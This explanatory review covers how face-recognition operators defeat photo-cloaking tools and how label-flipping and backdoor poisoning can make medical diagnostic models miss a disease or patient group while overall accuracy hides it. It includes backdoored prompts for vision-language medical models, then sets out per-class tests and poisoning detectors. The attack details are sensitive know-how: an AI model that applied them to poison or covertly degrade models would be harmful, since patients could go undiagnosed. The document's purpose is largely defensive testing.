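On WebFace, altered pictures raised the system's error from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The first version of Fawkes had computed its changes on WebFace and did not protect users against any other model. The second version used Celeb1M, where the error reached 100%. All three tools failed against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, once the researchers had retrained it on faces. They knew of no working face recognition system that used CLIP, so this result shows only what an operator could do.

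An update to the tool doesn't protect older photographs. When half of a user's pictures were altered with the first version of Fawkes and half with the second, Celeb1M got only 6% of new pictures wrong, because it could still use the older half. According to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a single unaltered picture among otherwise altered ones also reduces protection sharply. Most people already have such pictures online, or have friends who post them. An operator could also restrict the gallery to photographs from before these tools existed, because faces change slowly enough for old pictures to remain useful for years.

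Operators who don't want to wait for a better model can use the tools themselves to train one that recognises people in altered pictures. Researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey on public pictures of half the celebrities in their dataset and trained a model to give altered and unaltered pictures of the same person similar embeddings. The model then recognised people who had used the tools as well as it recognised anyone else. Another model detected altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so using the tools might draw police attention to people who try to avoid recognition.

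A tool could make this kind of preparation harder by giving every user a different, secret alteration, but nobody had managed to build one at the time. Such a tool wouldn't stop an operator who waited for a better model. Groups of users can also upload pictures designed to protect each other, but this does little for people whose unaltered pictures are already online.

The experiments probably made recognition easier for the operator than it is in practice, because the photo collections were tidy and only one person at a time used a tool. Two other conditions favoured the user. The researchers counted the system as wrong whenever its first guess was wrong, while a police officer might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. The user had also altered every photograph, which few people manage.

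Three web searches found no direct reply to the objection from the Fawkes team. When Fawkes launched, before the objection appeared, its co-developer Ben Zhao told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would keep "a significant role" in the long run. In December 2021, members of the team published a survey, Wenger, Shan and colleagues' *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, which compares the trade-offs of tools aimed at different stages of recognition. Fawkes was still available as a free download several years after its release, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025), by other researchers, proposes more diverse protection to counter recognition systems that change over time.

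An altered photograph may still work against an operator who keeps an old model and never checks for alterations, and temporary protection can be worth having. But the user can't see which model the operator runs or when it changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are most concerned about people who trust the tool and so post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. If the protection later fails, these people are worse off than if they had never used the tool.

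### The evidence in 2026

The most recent review of unlearnable data, *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that protection depends heavily on the operator's model. It covers 187 papers on keeping information out of models or removing it later, and tests six ways of making images unlearnable, using everyday photographs instead of faces. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on altered images and tested on clean ones. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, a more recent design. The ImageNet tests used 100 of its 1,000 classes.

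| Alteration of the training images | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 77.6% | 63.4% | 37.5% |
| One easy-to-learn pattern per class | 13.3% | 23.4% | 47.3% | 29.6% |
| One conspicuous pixel per class | 32.9% | 22.9% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Fowl and colleagues' method | 9.1% | 35.1% | 6.4% | 17.8% |

The class-wise pattern nearly stopped ResNet-18 from learning CIFAR-10, but on the larger ImageNet photographs it kept about three-quarters of its normal accuracy. Fowl and colleagues' method remained much more effective against ResNet-18, but ViT-Tiny still reached almost half its normal accuracy on both collections. Another class-wise method, whose designers sought a mathematical limit on what a model could learn, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, but ViT-Tiny still scored about 75%, close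 to its normal result.

Developers often train on cropped, flipped or otherwise varied copies of their images. This weakened the protection further, allowing ViT-Tiny to learn much more from the altered data. Zhang and colleagues also found that small adjustments to a finished model's weights could restore much of its accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They conclude that current methods don't reliably prevent unauthorised learning.

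This agrees with the objection from 2021 but doesn't test it directly. The models in the review were trained on the altered images, while a typical face recognition system uses a fixed model. The review also didn't cover the case where a protected person has a few unaltered pictures elsewhere on the web. Some newer tools are designed to work under the conditions that defeated older ones. For example, the review lists Segue (2025), whose alterations are meant to withstand image compression and varied copies. Its developers tested it on faces.

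Someone whose altered photographs have leaked information into a model might also ask the operator to delete them. The review tested three common machine unlearning methods on altered CIFAR-10 images, and some increased the leakage. With badly chosen settings, further training on the remaining data made the model better at recognising clean versions of the images it was supposed to unlearn. Unlearning could also make it easier for an outsider to tell that an image had been in the training data, even when the model's accuracy on that image had fallen.

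## How a diagnostic model can be made to miss one disease or one patient group

Wrong labels in the training data can be enough to make a diagnostic model miss a disease, so an attacker doesn't need the model file or a stored template. Medical training data contain many wrong labels even without an attack.

### Why wrong medical labels attract little attention

Almost anyone can check a photograph labelled "truck", but checking the label on a chest X-ray takes a radiologist, and radiologists make mistakes too. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) cite Garland, who found an error rate of 32% for abnormal chest X-rays and a daily error rate of 3% to 4% when normal X-rays were included. If readers had erred only on abnormal X-rays, these rates would mean that about one X-ray in nine was abnormal. When such readings become training labels, some sick patients are labelled healthy, and a label-flipping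 attacker adds more errors of the same kind.

The software that derives labels from written reports adds its own errors. If a radiologist writes that a shadow could be early pneumonia or nothing, the software must label it "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Some developers then count uncertain cases as negative, which is defensible but shifts the labels in the same direction as an attack would. Kulkarni and colleagues write that label poisoning may be hard to detect because of clinical bias, automatic labelling and disagreement between doctors.

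Wrong labels are even harder to notice when the disease is rare. Suppose a collection of 50,000 X-rays includes 200 that show a rare disease, and 1% of all labels, or 500, are wrong for ordinary reasons. If an attacker relabels 150 of the 200 as healthy, the total rises to about 650, or 1.3%. A radiologist who rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays would expect to find 13 errors instead of 10, and chance alone often produces a difference that small.

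The model's overall accuracy gives little warning either. *Poisoned Acoustics* notes that if a class makes up a share β of the examples, missing every one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most β, as long as accuracy on the other classes doesn't fall. For the rare disease in the example, β is 0.4%, so the drop would be at most 0.4 percentage points.

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* points out that natural differences between hospitals make malicious behaviour harder to spot in federated learning. A hospital whose updates suggest almost no cases of a disease may treat few patients with it, or its labels may be wrong. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a review of shared models in eye care, predicts that label poisoning and related attacks will matter more as these systems grow.

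Ordinary labeling errors often affect many classes and include both false and missed diagnoses. A cluster of missed diagnoses in one disease or patient group is therefore worth checking for poisoning, although doctors who underdiagnose certain patients produce the same pattern.

### Missed pneumonia in one group of patients

At the Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference in July 2024, Kulkarni and colleagues presented the most detailed medical experiment on removing a subgroup. They used 26,684 chest X-rays from a pneumonia detection challenge run by RSNA. Their main model was DenseNet121, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs.

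The researchers kept 5,520 images for testing and split the rest into a training set of about 18,500 and a validation set of about 2,660, which developers use to monitor the model during training and choose its settings. They repeated each experiment with five different divisions of the data (five-fold cross-validation), always keeping each patient's images in the same part.

The researchers attacked 17 groups, one at a time: the two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. In each attack, they changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the group's pneumonia labels to "no finding". The wrong labels went into the training and validation sets, but the test labels stayed correct.

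The attack can single out a patient group because chest X-rays contain information about traits such as age and sex, which earlier studies showed models can predict with high accuracy. During training, a network can therefore learn to link signs of pneumonia in a small chest with "no finding" and the same signs in an adult chest with "pneumonia", even though it isn't given the patients' ages.

To turn the model's scores into diagnoses, the researchers used Youden's method, which picks the threshold with the highest value of

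sensitivity + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears. They then measured the false negative rate for each group and for all patients together. The table gives the gap between the two for patients aged 0 to 20, at the two points on either side of the change.

| Pneumonia labels changed in the 0–20 group | False negative rate compared with all patients |
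|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points lower |
| 75% | 5 points higher |

Even after the attack had changed half of their pneumonia labels, the model missed these young patients less often than average. Neither gap was statistically significant on its own. But the group's false negative rate rose significantly as the share of changed labels went from 0% to 75%, while the rate for all patients did not change significantly. Anyone who compared the group with the average at 50% would have seen nothing wrong, although the model might already have become worse for these patients.

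The threshold may explain why the group fell behind so late, because a lower threshold means an attacker has to change more labels. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities, Youden's threshold equals the share of patients with the disease, which is usually far below 50%.

The damage took longer to appear in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This common summary measure is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For the 0–20 group, AUROC did not change significantly until more than 75% of the labels had changed, and at 100% it was 5 points below the overall figure. To see why, suppose healthy children score 0.05 and an attack lowers sick children's scores from 0.9 to 0.3. Every sick child still scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUROC for children remains perfect,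 but with a threshold of 0.5 the model now misses every sick child.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the attack harms the targeted group without affecting overall performance. This is nearly guaranteed when the group is small, because it contributes little to the overall rate. Patients aged 0–20 accounted for 415 of the 5,520 test images, or 7.5%, while women and girls accounted for 41%. If each group's share of the pneumonia cases was the same as its share of the images, a 10-point rise in the false negative rate would raise the overall rate by 0.75 points for the 0–20 group and about 4 points for women and girls. The conclusion is weaker for large groups because, with five models per setting, a 4-point change could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

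"Undetectable" in the paper's title means undetectable by these overall measures. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test any method for detecting or preventing the attack and left that to future work.

### What the vulnerability score measures

To compare the groups, the researchers subtracted the overall false negative rate from each group's rate and fitted a curve to the differences. The curve is

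y = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + νr))

where r is the share of changed labels, α moves the curve left or right, and ν, the vulnerability score, sets its slope. A positive score means that the group falls further behind as r grows, and a negative score means that it does better relative to everybody else. If the curve's midpoint lies at r = 50%, a score of 3.85 makes y rise from 0.13 to 0.87 as r goes from 0% to 100%. With a score of 0.94, it rises only from 0.38 to 0.62.

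The table gives each group's score when that group was the target. The image counts include images of patients without pneumonia. CheXpert and MIMIC are two other chest X-ray collections on which the researchers tested the same models.

| Targeted group | Training images | Original test set | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female patients | 8,071 | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Male patients | 10,436 | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
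| Age 0–20 | 1,071 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Age 20–40 | 4,682 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Age 40–60 | 8,149 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Age 60–80 | 4,380 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Over 80 | 224 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Male, age 0–20 | 638 | 3.16 | −0.06 | 1.02 |
| Female, age 0–20 | 433 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A hospital can't work out from the score how many patients the model would miss. The fitted curve can only take values between 0 and 1, but some of the real differences are negative, such as the 4 points for young patients, so the researchers must have converted the differences before fitting the curve. The results for the two sexes suggest that this conversion removed the size of the differences. Male patients supplied 59% of the test images, so their rate should be closer to the overall rate than the female patients' rate is. Yet when female patients were the target, they scored 3.91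 and male patients scored exactly −3.91.

The score is also unreliable for small groups. The test set had 50 images of patients over 80. If ten of those showed pneumonia, one more miss would raise the group's false negative rate by 10 percentage points. The group scored only 0.89, even though its average false negative rate differed greatly from the overall rate. Kulkarni and colleagues draw no conclusion from this group's result.

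An attack on one age band often affected neighbouring bands. When the researchers targeted patients aged 60 to 80, that band scored 2.54 and the 40–60 band scored 1.74. When they targeted the 20–40 band, the youngest patients scored 1.93. The clearest spillover came from the attack on girls and young women up to 20, who scored −0.18 while boys and young men of the same age scored 1.99. The model may have been unable to distinguish the sexes in young patients, so that wrong labels for one affected both. The score for girls and young women may also be mostly noise, because there were only 137 test images of them and not all showed pneumonia.

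The researchers repeated the attacks on sex and age groups with two other networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. As with DenseNet121, the 0–20 band was the most vulnerable and the 40–60 band the least, excluding the over-80s. But in both networks male patients had a higher score than female patients, the reverse of the main result. The paper therefore offers little support for the idea that women are easier to target.

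Whether smaller groups are more vulnerable depends on how vulnerability is scored. Kulkarni and colleagues tried two scores that they did not adopt, and on both, smaller groups were more vulnerable, with strong rank correlations between group size and vulnerability (−0.87 and −0.89). On the score they chose, the correlation was weak, in the opposite direction (0.34), and not significant. They preferred this score because it also identified untargeted groups that an attack had harmed.

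### The same models on other collections

The attacks kept much of their effect when the researchers tested the poisoned models on 191,023 X-rays from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC. The scores for female patients fell from 3.91 to 3.18 on CheXpert and 3.12 on MIMIC. The model had learned to treat these patients differently, so a buyer can't assume that a subgroup error will disappear because the training data came from somewhere else.

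The attack on the youngest patients did not transfer to either collection, which Kulkarni and colleagues attribute to the absence of children from both. The collections contain 1,702 and 1,489 images in the 0–20 band, but these presumably show patients near the top of that range, whose chests look like those of adults. The other results fit this explanation. When the attack targeted patients aged 20 to 40, the 0–20 band in CheXpert had the same score as the targeted band, 2.03. A hospital that checked the model on such a collection could not tell that it missed pneumonia in children.

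The false omission rate gave less consistent results than the false negative rate. For patients aged 60 to 80, the score based on false omissions was 2.06 on the original test set but −1.83 on CheXpert and −0.43 on MIMIC. The false omission rate depends partly on how common pneumonia is among the patients, so it can differ between hospitals even if the model's sensitivity stays the same.

### Later work on patient groups

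Fairness researchers have since run similar experiments, usually to imitate biased doctors or labelling software rather than an attacker. The wrong labels affect training the same way in either case.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) returns to the experiment in which a quarter of one group's positive cases were labelled negative. For each combination of dataset and patient trait, the researchers trained ten models on the wrong labels and ten on the right ones. When they divided MIMIC patients by sex, accuracy also fell significantly for the group whose labels were all correct. They believe the model learned a separate rule for each sex, so it had fewer images from which to learn the rule for the correctly labelled group.

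Wrong labels in the validation set can greatly increase the damage. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes models that classified breast density on mammograms. The researchers mislabelled training images from one manufacturer's machines, whose images a model can recognise by appearance. When these machines had produced most of the images, the model's sensitivity on their images was 89.8% if the validation labels were correct and 51.8% if those labels were biased too. Kulkarni and colleagues changed both the training and validation labels, so their results apply to an attacker, or a source of error, that reaches both. An attack on the training labels alone might have done less harm.

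*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), a direct follow-up to their work, used a pretrained model to turn CT scans into embeddings and trained a second model to predict lung cancer from them. The researchers flipped between 0% and 100% of the cancer labels of one sex and measured unfairness on a scale where 0 means equal error rates for men and women. With the original embeddings, unfairness came close to 1 as they flipped more of the men's labels. After they processed the embeddings to remove demographic information, it never exceeded 0.046.

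That second result is weak reassurance, because a model that missed every cancer in both sexes would also score 0. If a model can't tell men from women, it learns from the wrong labels for men and the correct labels for women together, so the harm may spread to both groups. The flips also appear to have gone in both directions, so healthy men were labeled as having cancer. At a 100% flip rate, this teaches a model to reverse its answers for men, so it diagnoses cancer in healthy men as well as missing it in those who have it.

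### Removing a whole disease

Few medical experiments have used poisoning without a trigger to make a model miss an entire disease. Web searches found none on skin lesions or tissue slides that reported results for each class.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) presents a method that calculates in advance how much damage a given amount of corrupted data could do. In a small test on retinal scans, the researchers trained a model to tell two eye diseases from healthy eyes. They then retrained its last layers on images that included a third condition, drusen (small deposits under the retina), with a random subset of the drusen images labelled "healthy". Accuracy dropped significantly but stayed within the calculated limits. The test resembles a hospital adding a new disease to an existing model and getting some of the new labels wrong. However, the reported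 accuracy doesn't separate drusen from the two diseases the model was first trained to detect.

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, trained a model to sort electrocardiograms by type of heartbeat. In split federated learning, each hospital runs the first layers of the model on its own recordings and sends the intermediate results to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The server also receives the labels, but it can't compare them with the recordings.

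Some of the simulated hospitals were malicious. They relabelled one type of heartbeat as another in the targeted attack, changed labels at random in the untargeted attack, and replaced labels with their opposites in the "distance-based" attack. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla found that the targeted attack had less impact than the other two. But an attack on one class can only cause errors in that class, so it will seem to have less impact than attacks on all classes, even if the model can no longer recognise the relabelled heartbeats.

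Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's terms can also mislead a reader looking for attacks on a single disease. Their example of the distance-based attack is a model with two labels, "disease has occurred" and "disease has not occurred", and an attacker who replaces the first with the second. With only two labels, label flipping removes a disease in exactly this way. They expect this attack to be especially harmful.

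Clear results for each class are available only outside medicine. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* (2025) describes a shared model that sorts faults in electricity supply. When 10% of the participants were malicious, accuracy on one type of fault fell from about 96% to nearly 0%, while the other types were largely unaffected. The malicious participants trained on bad data and also scaled up their model updates to override everyone else's, which makes the attack a form of model poisoning. The method isn't specific to electricity, but a hospital network with rare diseases, uneven data and limits on update size could respond quite differently.

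The evidence that poisoning could remove a whole disease from a diagnostic model comes mainly from experiments with ordinary images and from Kulkarni and colleagues' results for patient groups. The mechanism is the same, so medical images are very probably vulnerable too. It is much less certain how many wrong labels an attacker would need to remove a particular disease.

### Attacks that spare ordinary patients

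Most research on poisoned medical models concerns backdoors, so its often very high success rates describe triggered inputs only.

Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, attacked models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The models use 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, for each of the first 48 hours. Staff rarely have time to record everything, and on average 57% of the entries are missing. The trigger was a particular pattern of missing entries.

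The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and suits data in which few patients die. Poisoning 2% of the training records lowered it by up to 0.45 on records with the trigger and by about 0.01 on average on normal ones. The researchers also aimed the attack at patients who weigh more than 80 kg. The test records in that attack still carried the trigger, so the results don't show whether the model also performed worse for heavy patients without it. The small loss on normal records doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over all patients.

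In a federated system, backdoors sometimes harm ordinary patients as well. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which match images with written descriptions. Five simulated hospitals jointly adapted such a model to medical images. Most of the study concerns images altered by an attacker once the model is in use, but one experiment planted a backdoor during training. The table gives that experiment's results for bowel tissue slides in nine classes, at the weakest of three attack settings. The four methods in the table differ in how they combine the hospitals' models.

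| Training method | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after it, without the trigger | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.74% | 18.69% | 99.93% |
| FedBN | 72.88% | 39.53% | 49.09% |
| FedPer | 75.75% | 82.17% | 9.40% |
| FedProx | 75.45% | 76.00% | 50.65% |

Only the model trained with FedProx behaved like a textbook backdoor, misclassifying half of the triggered images without losing accuracy on the others. It probably hadn't lost a class either, because losing one class of average size out of nine would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points unless other classes had improved to make up for it.

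FedAvg, which averages the hospitals' updates, became nearly useless for everyone. On kidney cells, the FedAvg and FedPer models both had an accuracy of exactly 32.07% without the trigger and an attack success of 100% with it, at all three settings. A model that gives every image the same answer would produce these figures, so FedAvg may have failed through flooding rather than the loss of one class.

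A file much smaller than a whole model can also carry a backdoor. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) examined medical foundation models, which learn from large collections of medical images and text. Hospitals then adapt these models to their own tasks. One way to do so is to leave the model unchanged and learn a prompt, a short series of numbers placed before each disease name. The model turns each prompt and name into an embedding and picks the disease whose embedding is closest to that of the image. Hospitals can easily share such prompts or download them from public websites.

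An earlier version of the attack achieved success rates of over 90% while maintaining accuracy on unaltered images. Khan and colleagues tested whether a poisoned prompt still works after someone copies it to a different model. Across four models and six collections of chest X-rays and tissue slides, the backdoor carried over unevenly. A prompt could transfer well from one model to another but badly in the other direction, and the outcome also depended on the images.

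Hospitals that use different models may therefore have the same fault if they share a prompt. But the attacker in this study also has to add faint noise and a small patch to a patient's scan, and patients with unaltered scans should receive their usual diagnosis. The prompt helps determine where each disease's embedding lies, so a faulty prompt might in principle make a model miss a disease on ordinary scans too.

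## How to test whether a class has been lost

A model that has lost a disease class misclassifies ordinary images of that disease, so a tester can run the model on known cases and count how many it identifies correctly. The tester has to count each class separately because overall accuracy hardly changes when a model loses a rare class. Backdoors are harder to test for because the tester doesn't know the trigger that activates them.

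### Why accuracy barely moves

A model's accuracy is the average of its sensitivities for all classes, weighted by how common each class is in the test set:

accuracy = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + π_K s_K

Here π_k is the share of test images that belong to class k, and s_k is the model's sensitivity for that class. "Healthy" counts as a class too, and its sensitivity is the model's specificity. If only s_k changes, accuracy changes by π_k times that change. Losing a class therefore lowers accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set, which is the limit that *Poisoned Acoustics* gives.

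Suppose the model in the screening programme with 100,000 exams and 600 cancers has a specificity of 95%, and an attack lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 10%.

| Measure | Calculation | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.006 × sensitivity + 0.994 × specificity | 94.97% | 94.49% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Sensitivity for cancer | cancers found / 600 | 90% | 10% |

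Accuracy can even rise, because a model that now classifies cancers as healthy may also raise fewer false alarms. If its specificity rose from 95% to 95.5%, it would correctly clear 497 more healthy women while missing 480 more cancers, so its overall accuracy would increase slightly. A program that cleared every woman would be 99.4% accurate.

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the classes' sensitivities, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. It works well for detecting a lost class in a two-class model, but the drop gets smaller as classes are added. An 80-point drop in one class's sensitivity lowers balanced accuracy by 8 points with ten classes, 2 points with 40, and only 0.15 points in a closed-set face recognition system with 530 people. With more than a few classes, the tester needs the sensitivity of each one.

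*Poisoned Acoustics* also recommends checking each class, and rates this check as effective against label flipping but not against backdoors. However, the check would have caught the paper's own backdoor. When the 48 relabelled truck recordings also carried a trigger, the model misclassified 94.87% of trucks as cars, with or without the trigger. A backdoor aimed at a rare class can therefore cause the model to lose that class.

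### What the test has to include

The test labels need a different source from the training labels. If the same software labelled both sets, both contain the same wrong "no finding" labels, and the model is scored as correct when it repeats them. If the software relabelled every case of a disease, the test set has no cases labelled with it, and the confusion matrix has no row where the loss could show. Kulkarni and colleagues could measure the damage from their attacks because they did not change the test labels.

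A hospital can ask radiologists to label a sample of images again without showing them the old labels or the model's answers. Evidence that doesn't depend on the image, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis, is even better. The sample has to include images labelled "healthy", because any pneumonia cases that an attacker relabelled are among them.

The tester then calculates sensitivity for every class, and for each class within every patient group. A model's overall sensitivity for a disease can stay high even when the model misses the disease in a small group, just as its accuracy can stay high when it misses a rare class.

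Breaking results down by group requires demographic data on the patients, and Kulkarni and colleagues warn that an attack can go unnoticed when those data are missing. The test set also has to contain the group in question. Their external collections included no children, which hid one of the groups they had poisoned.

Low sensitivity may just mean that the test images are difficult. To rule this out, the tester can run an earlier or independently sourced model on the same images and use McNemar's test, which compares the numbers of cases that only one of the two models finds. If the models are equally good, each of these cases is equally likely to have been found by either model. Suppose that the earlier model finds 36 of 40 pneumonias and the new one finds 30, with seven found only by the earlier model and one found only by the new one. If the models were equally good, a split at least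 this unfavourable to the new model would have a probability of 9/256, or 3.5%.

Comparing the current model with an earlier one helps only if the earlier one predates the corruption. A model from another supplier may avoid that problem, unless both suppliers trained on the same public collection. The comparison is useful even without labels, because a radiologist can read the recent X-rays on which only one model reported pneumonia.

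### How many cases the test needs

Ten known cases are enough to notice that a model has lost nearly a whole class. If its sensitivity is really 90%, the probability that it finds five or fewer of the ten is

Σ C(10, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(10−i), for i from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.0016

or about 0.16%. With a sensitivity of 10%, it would almost certainly find five or fewer. But if sensitivity had fallen only to 80%, that result would occur about 3% of the time, so ten cases reveal little about moderate damage.

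For smaller losses, a standard approximation gives the number of cases needed:

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the expected sensitivity and p₁ is the lower sensitivity the tester wants to detect. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm for a sound model to about 5% (one-sided), and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the damage (the test's power). By this formula, the tester needs 69 cases to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. With 70 cases, the tester would raise the alarm at 12 or more misses. An exact calculation gives a 4% chance of that many misses for the sound model and 77% for the damaged one.

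| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Known cases needed | Screening exams needed to collect them, at 6 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | About 250 | 42,000 |
| 80% | About 70 | 12,000 |
| 70% | About 20 | 3,300 |
| 50% | 8 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 2 | 330 |

The last two rows come from exact calculations, because the approximation is poor for small numbers. Two misses out of two are enough in theory to suspect a nearly complete loss, but one of the labels could be wrong, or both cases could be unusually difficult. The last column shows why testers usually gather known cases from archives instead of testing on a random sample of patients.

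Testing many classes and groups produces false alarms. Forty findings in ten patient groups make 400 combinations, and a 5% test on each would flag about 20 for a sound model. The stricter rule, which flags a combination when the model finds five or fewer of ten cases, would flag fewer than one on average. A tester can start with the stricter rule and then retest any flagged combination on new cases.

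Some combinations have too few cases for a useful test. If a model finds all three known cases, its sensitivity could still be as low as 37%, because a model with that sensitivity would find all three 5% of the time. The tester should report such a combination as untested, give the number of cases, and look for more in archives or at other hospitals. Rotated copies of an image or repeated scans of one patient don't count as new cases, since the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

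Merging patient groups provides more cases but can hide the loss. If a model detects a disease in 1 of 10 affected children and 81 of 90 affected adults, its combined sensitivity is 82%, even though its sensitivity for children is only 10%. Until there are enough cases to test the smaller group separately, the hospital can have a doctor read that group's images without relying on the model.

### Testing face recognition one person at a time

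Losing a person who isn't in the test set doesn't lower the measured accuracy, because accuracy is calculated only from the people in the set. Zehavi and colleagues saw this with a second version of FaceNet, trained on different photographs. After they removed one randomly chosen person, the model failed to match 97.67% of that person's image pairs, but its average benchmark accuracy rose from 98.30% to 98.33%.

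The operator therefore has to measure the false non-match rate for each enrolled person. At a staff entrance, this means taking several new pictures of every employee and comparing each with the employee's stored template. Suppose the normal rate is 2% and the operator flags anyone who fails at least three of five comparisons. If failures were independent, this test would wrongly flag an average of about 0.4 people in a workforce of 5,000, and it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging someone whom the system misses 95% of the time.

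Real failures are not independent, because pictures taken on the same day share the same light and haircut, so the operator should take the pictures over several days. Comparing the new pictures with each other adds less information than it seems to, because one blurred picture can spoil four of the ten pairs that five pictures make.

Door logs can supply much of the evidence of whether a class has been lost if employees also present a badge, although some of the people refused may be impostors. A watchlist system keeps no record of the people it misses, so its operator needs to test it with photographs of each listed person that are not in the gallery.

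A supplier can't run these tests before the sale because it doesn't know whom its customers will enrol. The operator can't test for new employees until they join, so it should take a few extra pictures of each one at enrolment and test the classifier on them straight away.

If someone repeatedly fails to match their stored template, the operator can compare that person's new pictures with each other. If the pictures match each other, the problem is probably the template. If they don't, the problem is the model or the pictures, and running the same pictures through an independent model should show which.

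Zehavi and colleagues also describe a check for edited weights that needs no pictures. The last layer of a face model multiplies its input by a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions its output can take. Training is noisy, so the matrix normally has the highest possible rank, which is 512 for FaceNet. The basic form of the edit deletes one direction for each person removed, so the rank falls to 511 after one removal and 502 after ten.

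A tester finds the rank by computing the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each independent direction, and counting those that are not zero. The edit barely changed the distribution of the other singular values, so the tester has to look for the zero itself. A low rank can have a legitimate cause, since developers sometimes reduce the rank to make a model smaller. Zehavi and colleagues report that a modified version of the edit evades this check, so a full rank doesn't rule out tampering.

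### Searching the training data for poisoned examples

Two widely used methods, both designed to find backdoors, search the training data for groups of images that a model represents unusually. They are much less likely to find a lost class.

The first comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They train a network on the suspect data and record its internal representation R(x) of every training image x, a list of numbers from one of its later layers. They then sort these lists by label and subtract the average for each label. Within each label, they find the direction v along which the lists vary most, and give each image the score

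score = ((R(x) − average) · v)²

If a minority of the images share a trigger, the network learns to rely on it. This pushes their representations away from those of the other images, so they receive the highest scores. The tester removes the highest-scoring images under each label and trains a new network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. In one attack, 250 triggered images labelled as birds made the network misclassify 74.2% of triggered test images. The method missed 57 of the 250, but after retraining on the remaining images, the network misclassified only 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The tester has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images and remove 1.5 times that number from every label, so clean images are lost too. A rare disease with few images could lose a large share of them.

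Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the average representations of poisoned and clean images are at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, where ε is the share of images under one label that are poisoned and σ is an upper limit on the spread of each group's representations in any direction. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ. If about 50,000 X-rays are labelled "healthy", the 150 relabelled ones in the earlier rare-disease example make up only 0.3%, and the required distance is about 45σ. The method may still work at shorter distances.

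In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a network on the suspect data. They record the outputs of its last hidden layer for each image, compress them to ten numbers and split the images under each label into two clusters. When they poisoned 10% of a set of handwritten digits, nearly all the poisoned images fell into a separate cluster.

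The clustering method always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the tester has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. The relative size of the clusters is one clue. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. A more reliable test is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify that cluster's images. If most of them get a different label from the one in the training data, they are probably poisoned. This test would fail if every case of a disease were mislabeled, because the new model would have no correct examples of the disease.

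### The September 2026 evaluation

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026), a preprint, tests both methods on CIFAR-10 and on 4,708 chest X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. To poison the X-rays, Tamang added a small white square to some that showed pneumonia and labelled them normal. The table gives averages over five training runs. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

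| Images | Share of dataset poisoned | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Clustering, poisoned images found | Both combined, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
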